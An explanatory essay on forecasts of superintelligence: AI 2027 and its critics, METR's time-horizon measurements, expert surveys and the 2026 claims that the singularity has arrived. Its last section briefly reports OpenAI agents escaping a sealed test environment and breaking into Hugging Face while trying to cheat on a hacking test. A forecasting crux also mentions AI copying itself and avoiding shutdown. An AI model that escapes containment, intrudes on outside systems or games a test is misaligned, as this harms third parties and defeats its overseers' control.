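*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for superintelligence but never called its arrival that year more likely than not. The forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

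Lifland explained the choice on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague forecasts are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. Adding detail can greatly reduce the chance that a whole forecast comes true. If four steps each have a 70 percent chance of happening on time once the previous one has, the chance that all four happen on time is only 24 percent.

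### METR's time horizon

The main measurement behind the superhuman coder is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and relies on estimates for some tasks that nobody has timed reliably.
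2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *s* is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of tasks that take a person half an hour, so its 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. *AI 2027* used the 80 percent horizon.

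A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone, which is usually much less. The horizon is also a poor guide to messier work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, like work a new freelancer could do. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
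| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's table of January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The choice of tasks affects the values more than this correction did. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks and 3.6 hours on the enlarged set.

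The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date used to measure it. The 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019. The journalist and author Dror Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives METR's later figures as 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Going from 16 hours to one working year (2,000 hours) would take seven doublings, or four years at the slowest of these rates and two at the fastest.

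METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system solves most of the longest tasks available, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and a few extra successes can change the estimate greatly. As of early September 2026, the latest entry in METR's log was from 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview and this warning.

### A curve that reaches infinity

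The forecasters extended METR's trend to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined their code and concluded in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model had neither empirical support nor a good theoretical reason for its shape.

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 percent of their probability. It starts with an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, which add up to 45 months however many there are:

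H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

where *t* is the number of months since the start. The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, wherever it began. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half of working time, as Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, assumed. The curve gets there from 15 minutes in 29 months. From 15 *nanoseconds*, a starting point 60 billion times lower, it takes 45 months. A model in which current ability matters so little can't draw much support from measurements of current ability.

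The forecasters labelled the model's alternative case "exponential", but it was also super-exponential because they assumed in every case that AI would speed up research. When titotal projected this assumption back in time, it implied that AI progress was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

METR had only 11 data points at the time. To show how weakly they constrain a forecast, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, and both matched the data closely. By 2030, one curve reached infinity while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Under six plausible interpretations of the same data, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. METR had compared three curve shapes on models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than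 a hyperbola.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They still concluded that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. Their revised model gave this a 25 to 40 percent chance, and still more than 10 percent without the built-in acceleration. They defended the acceleration by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted some numbers to his existing beliefs unintentionally.

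On the shape of the curve, titotal has the better case, because the argument about very long tasks is an untested intuition. However, later data have not refuted the accelerating curve. Horizons since 2025 have grown much faster than the trend of doubling every seven months, as the forecasters expected, but a steady doubling every 4.5 months would have produced similar results. Four doublings take 15.5 months on the accelerating curve and 18 on the steady one. Ten doublings take 29 months on the accelerating curve and 45 on the steady one. That gap would be easy to see, but by then the horizon would be over 250 hours, far beyond what METR can measure. Ord pointed out that even an infinite horizon would only show perfect reliability on METR's kind of task.

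### The authors' grades

Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published its first grades in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the estimated pace of actual progress with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction. Overall, it estimates that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
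- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80 percent horizon moved at 104 percent of the pace in the forecasters' model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph that titotal had criticized.

The horizon result shows how much a grade can depend on which version of a prediction is graded. The grade also depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category, which gave the 65 percent. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The graders chose the lowest of these figures and published the other two.

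In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was "more like 75%". The next month Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. There is a case for dropping an old miss, because it is weaker evidence of the current pace, but the new figure is not comparable with the 65 percent.

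The graders also listed predictions that had failed. China had not merged its AI projects, AI companies had not reached the security level in the story, and survey results on how much the public cares about AI had hardly changed. The estimated speedup of research from AI scored very low, mostly because the graders had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, as one of them explained in a comment at Second Thoughts.

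Nobody independent has repeated the whole grading the way volunteers regraded Kurzweil's predictions, and many of the qualitative verdicts depend on judgement. For example, the graders counted "the world sees its first glimpse of AI agents" as correct, although OpenAI's Operator was already on sale when they wrote the prediction.

The February report set three markers for the end of 2026: $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours), and a research multiplier of 1.9. METR's tasks cannot confirm a horizon that long. The multiplier is easier to compare with METR's November report on Anthropic. In the scenario, about half of all progress comes from algorithms, so a multiplier of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. METR's central estimate was a doubling of the pace, mostly due to AI. That would put actual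 progress level with the scenario or ahead of it, while the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, would put it behind.

### Later, then earlier

The forecasters' medians for an AI that matches top experts moved later throughout 2025, as AI Futures Project records.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
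| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the July 2025 change in his forecast to corrections to the timeline model and to a METR trial, which found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. He changed his forecast again in November after early results from a new model.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The update estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one.

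The forecast dates moved slightly earlier in August, then moved earlier again in November after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes the November update in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). His only disagreement is that he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### Learning or protection

A revision counts as learning if a new observation prompted it and the revised forecast could fail a new test. A revision that only moves the date beyond what the evidence can test protects the forecast from refutation. Lakatos proposed a similar standard for amended theories.

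By that standard, most of the revisions count as learning. The forecasters moved their date both earlier and later, whereas people who only wanted to rescue a failing date would keep moving it later. METR's trial and its faster doubling times were both observations the forecasters did not control. They had also published their method, which is to compare the story with events and stretch or compress the rest of it to match.

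The lower horizon requirement is harder to defend because no one has observed what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo could therefore change that number without any new measurement. Apart from the model's settings, AI Futures Project attributes the biggest gap between his forecast and Lifland's to "a pure vibes-level difference".

In August, Lifland and colleagues partly solved this problem by adding a second measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. His lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, would delay it to the spring of 2030.

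This version allows a new test of the forecast, because uplift should reach about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. But uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that these figures were probably too low.

Kokotajlo became more confident because methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weak evidence because he chose the settings for every method. Its authors also admit in the update that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

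The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date will not count against the forecasts. This condition is reasonable for a technical forecast, but it leaves the same loophole as Chalmers's defeaters.

### From early milestones to late ones

*AI 2027* explains why its success so far only partly supports its later predictions. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which its authors call much less predictable. They thought AI could plausibly take five times as long as they described to go from good engineer to superintelligence.

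Someone who expects fast progress but a weak feedback loop, as Naam does, would have predicted similar revenue and coding tools for 2026, so the likelihood ratio for those milestones is close to 1. People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts the views of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize on how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI.

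Evidence about research judgement is more relevant to the later steps, because OpenBrain's superhuman coders still depend on people to choose good experiments. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports a test by P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. Sceptics who expected judgement to remain a human strength would not have predicted this result. But the test had only eight tasks, and it did not cover choosing which problem to study.

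If every remaining step slips in proportion, the grades imply the following dates.

| Pace since April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The end of 2027 can therefore refute the original story without refuting the slower versions. At three quarters of the original pace, the last day of 2027 corresponds to late April in the story, when the multiplier is at least 4 and overall progress about 2.5 times as fast as without AI. Several observations at that point would count against even the slower version:

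- Leading AI companies would still give up their AI coding tools before their human programmers.
- Coding uplift is still around 3, when Kokotajlo's settings imply about 9.
- Measurements inside the companies, like METR's at Anthropic, still show progress no more than twice as fast as before.

A superhuman coder followed by no further speedup would damage the forecast more than any of these, because the rest of the scenario depends on that speedup. A missed date alone would count little against the forecasters. In 2025 they gave a 25 to 40 percent chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. If none does, that forecast earns a Brier score between 0.06 and 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

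Critics have made predictions for the same deadline. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one critic predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will happen. METR's November report already casts doubt on the first prediction, unless the critic specifies how much speedup counts as meaningful.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* warns that outsiders may be slow to settle such forecasts if companies keep their most powerful systems to themselves, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. But in July 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. At three quarters of the scenario's pace, a real company would release a comparable model around the spring of 2028, and anyone could test it.

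## What experts believe and whether evidence changes it

The *AI 2027* forecasters give a reason each time they change a predicted date. Most people who have predicted when human-level AI will arrive did so in a book, a talk or a questionnaire, and few said what would change their minds. Writers on the singularity often quote these dates as evidence, assuming that people who build AI know roughly when it will match us. Part of that assumption can be checked, because some of the dates have passed and pollsters have asked AI researchers the same questions several times since 2016.

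### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature. Armstrong, who also organized the gradings of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

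Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had clustered about as many years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like amateur ones, and that both looked like past predictions that had failed.

A predicted date about twenty years away suits the forecaster because it is close enough to make today's research seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the current stage of the forecaster's career.

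Another theory is that people expect the machines to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, a singularity forecast would reflect the forecaster's age and hopes and provide very little evidence about technology. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, compared with about 17 percent if dates were scattered evenly over sixty years.

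AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tested the theory another way in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, older forecasters would expect a shorter wait than younger ones. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. Age therefore does not explain the predicted dates, though some individuals may still be thinking wishfully.

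The comparison between experts and non-experts has held up less well. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the comparison to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one of its eight categories was "expert authority", so experts who had offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession.

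| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small, and the difference doesn't show which group is right. Someone who thinks general AI is close has more reason to work on it, so optimism may lead people into the field rather than result from working in it.

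AI Impacts also removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be about equally far away. If they had been closing in on a fixed date, the later forecasters should have expected a shorter wait. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show that the predicted date always recedes.

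Collections of famous predictions also make experts as a whole seem more confident than they are, because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later.

### How a question's wording moves the date

Surveys avoid that problem by asking people who had not planned to make a prediction. Since 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators have asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences to estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The surveys define this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys asked other respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable.

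The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its results appear in a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
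|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear. Respondents may picture a nurse or judge when they read "occupation", but something a computer could plausibly do when they read "task".

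Experts in the same survey gave 2042 as the date for human-level AI when the question was worded one way and 2098 when it was worded another way, a difference of 56 years. Eight years of AI progress moved the first date by only 19 years.

The changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because a consistently biased measure can still show a change. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for both versions of the question, by 12 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. The most obvious cause was a development researchers had seen, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT during that period.

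Researchers have also moved their forecasts later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for even odds had moved from 2062 to 2076. A new sample, surveyed at the same time, gave 2060 and expected many specific achievements sooner than the 2016 sample had. Faster progress on individual tasks evidently did not bring the final date forward by much.

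Only 10 percent of the people invited to take the 2024 survey responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers their answers from April and May 2026. The median panelist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.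 An expert who held both median views would give it roughly a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050.

The definition was strict, requiring the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the AI Impacts sample had expected a harder milestone by 2042: machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply. The panel answered 16 months later, after rapid progress, yet gave a later date for the easier milestone. Differences between samples and questions can therefore affect forecasts more than 16 months of news does.

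Even the Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording. In one question, panelists had to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress, but the Institute first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities. The blogger titotal, who had criticized the *AI 2027* model, explained the error, and according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its report.

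Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and the site scores the results, defines AI milestones by lists of tests. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the first "weakly general" AI at August 2028. To qualify, one system must pass a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and master an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters put the first "general" AI at October 2032, based on a harder list that includes a long interrogation by judges and assembling a model car. Metaculus users have an advantage over most survey respondents because they get regular feedback on short-term questions. However, neither list mentions progress speeding up.

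A survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth, which bears more directly on the singularity. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement (2026), in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that all the groups except the AI specialists expected growth to stay below 4 percent a year even if AI advanced rapidly by 2030. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War under the fastest scenarios. But Nordhaus set his threshold for an economic singularity at 20 percent. A person can therefore expect very capable AI within a few years without expecting an economic singularity in that time.

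### Opinions about an intelligence explosion

Surveys seldom include a question about an intelligence explosion itself, but AI Impacts' surveys do. Respondents read a short version of the argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent that year thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct.

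Respondents seemed more confident about changes over longer periods. The median respondent gave an 80 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at every profession. These answers fit Chalmers's slower timetable.

Someone who has no idea might also answer "about even." In 2022, hardly any researcher had seen an AI system make a real contribution to AI research, so the answers reflect what people thought of an argument rather than what they had observed.

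By 2025, some experts had more evidence to draw on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September of that year for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

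That divide has two natural explanations. Company researchers see results before anyone else does, which would make their opinion better evidence. They also chose to join these companies, often hold shares in them, and work with colleagues who made the same choice, all of which could bias them. Both explanations could also apply to a larger comparison. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that in August 2026, 91 percent of 1,334 Anthropic employees expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The poll alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from knowledge. Comparing the staff's 2024 forecasts for 2026 with what happened could show this, if the company published those forecasts.

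Experts disagree even about whether AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists. In a small online poll run by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026, 26 percent of 103 researchers said it did, while 35 percent thought it was between three and 25 years away. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the poll. A sample this small is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But researchers who read the same publications are unlikely to disagree this much over the facts alone. The definition required AI to build a better version of itself with "reduced" human involvement, and someone thinking of today's coding agents will read "reduced" differently from someone imagining a laboratory with no people in it.

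### Forecasts that were too low

Predictions about specific tests are easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the predictions of superforecasters and subject experts included how well AI would do on academic benchmarks. The Institute checked these predictions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress. The clearest underestimate concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians. An AI won gold in July 2025, but superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at only 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent.

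In 2026 the Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

These misses undermine the idea that experts always exaggerate, which readers of the older predictions might have taken from Armstrong and Sotala. They also give some reason to bring the panel's later dates forward, though how far is uncertain, because a forecaster can be too pessimistic about mathematics problems and still be right about how long it takes to automate a whole profession. A forecasting record on tests is even weaker evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up.

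### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky had both thought about intelligence explosions for years, and they disagreed publicly about the same contest. Christiano expects a fairly gradual transition, in which weaker systems do a great deal of visible and profitable work before much stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky expects a more sudden jump. In late 2021 they had trouble finding a near-term question on which these views would lead to different predictions.

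Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky chose to forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In February 2022, Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem in the contest below 4 percent.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. Yudkowsky won the main question, while Christiano's second prediction held.

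Yudkowsky and Christiano both considered it unlikely that an AI would win gold, so neither outcome could have settled much. If we take 16 percent as Yudkowsky's probability and 8 percent as Christiano's, the likelihood ratio is 2, and someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view of AI progress a weight of about 67 percent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the weight on his view would have risen only from 50 to 52 percent.

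Even the factor of 2 overstates the evidence for a sudden explosion. It measures whose probability was better for one contest, and Yudkowsky could have given the higher number because he was less sure what AI would fail at. Progress toward the result also looks fairly gradual. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one point short of gold that year, although they needed up to three days for some problems. This sequence would not have surprised someone who expected steady but very fast improvement.

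Still, unlike most arguments about the singularity, the bet required each man to write down a number before the event, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected the result all along.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt to find such questions. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried group were subject experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued online and by video, and searched for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

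The project measured beliefs about catastrophe, not about the singularity. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A person can expect an intelligence explosion that goes well, or a catastrophe without any explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, gives these medians:

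| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95 percent of economically relevant fields, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed the sceptics' estimates, and many participants whose estimates did change attributed this to something other than the arguments. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

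The last two rows bear most directly on the singularity. Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking this century, but they differed by 405 years on when it would take over directing events. The sceptics apparently accepted something like Chalmers's first premise but doubted that extreme consequences would follow quickly. The Institute lists the reason for this gap among its open questions. It may partly be that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

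One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median members of the two groups by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 percent, on average across the possible answers. More familiar topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities, were weak cruxes.

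The small number is unsurprising, because two people who knew of a question that would bring them together, and roughly agreed on the likely answer, could move closer straight away. But 5 percent is an average, and a rare result could still have a large effect. The participants also had only two months to search for cruxes in 2023, when AI agents were not yet doing much useful research. Cruxes about the speed of AI research might narrow disagreements more today, particularly disagreements about the singularity rather than extinction.

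Another highly informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but it means that many survey respondents may have taken their view from the same few people, so a thousand answers represent fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

### When an expert's opinion is evidence

Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychologists' findings about which kinds of judgement improve with experience. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, learn quickly whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. Weather forecasters have all these advantages, but people who predict the date of a singularity have almost none, and they have had no practice because the event has never happened.

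By the same test, experts deserve more trust on smaller questions. An engineer who has trained many models can say with good reason how long the next run will take. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished such "grind", where enough work and money produce the result, from "insight", where somebody must have a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem. A forecaster who uses computing trends to date the arrival of human-level AI assumes that only grind remains, and needs to argue for that. In a later study of five famous AI predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that forecasting models were better than unaided judgement. The record of *AI 2027* suggests that using a model helps only so far, because forecasters also choose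 its settings by judgement.

Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders should trust experts when they agree, but should conclude that the experts do not know when their estimates of the chance of extinction run from almost nothing to 100 percent. Experts also disagree widely on less dramatic questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter at 30 percent.

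Hanania's rule works for the date of a singularity but discards too much on other questions. Worried experts and sceptical superforecasters both put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly every field by 2100 at about 90 percent. That agreement deserves some weight because the two groups disagree about so much else, and a reader who considers such AI impossible has reason to ask what both have missed.

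Expert testimony also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a company's researchers are 90 percent likely to say AI is speeding up their work if it is, and 60 percent likely to say so if it isn't, because they are enthusiastic. Their report then has a ratio of 1.5. If they had a record of admitting disappointing results, that 60 percent might be 20 percent, and the ratio would be 4.5, making the same report three times as strong as evidence.

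Expert opinions are most useful when the experts say what would change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 percent chance and superforecasters 8 percent. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. For the superforecasters, an increase from 8 to 18 percent would mean treating that achievement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If AI reaches that level and they still answer 8 percent, without naming other evidence that offsets it, they will be holding to their estimate regardless of the evidence.

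## The 2026 claims that the singularity has arrived

Most surveyed researchers still expect human-level AI to be years or decades away, but in 2026 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had already begun. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said it was close. A claim about the present should be easier to check than a forecast, because nobody has to wait for a date. However, none of the three defined the singularity, and whether it has begun depends on the definition used.

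### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis said

In January 2026 Musk posted on X that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In late July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent AI advances, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The post he replied to mentioned an incident from that month, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills.

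Musk pointed to such break-ins and to newly solved mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it doesn't show that the singularity has arrived, since pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic fifty years ago.

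Altman made his claim on the *Relentless* podcast, released on 25 July, when the host asked what drives the heads of technology companies. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, and "This is the moment." He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about it over lunch without taking it seriously. *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also said AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. His evidence was therefore the contrast between what he once expected and what he sees now, rather than a measurement.

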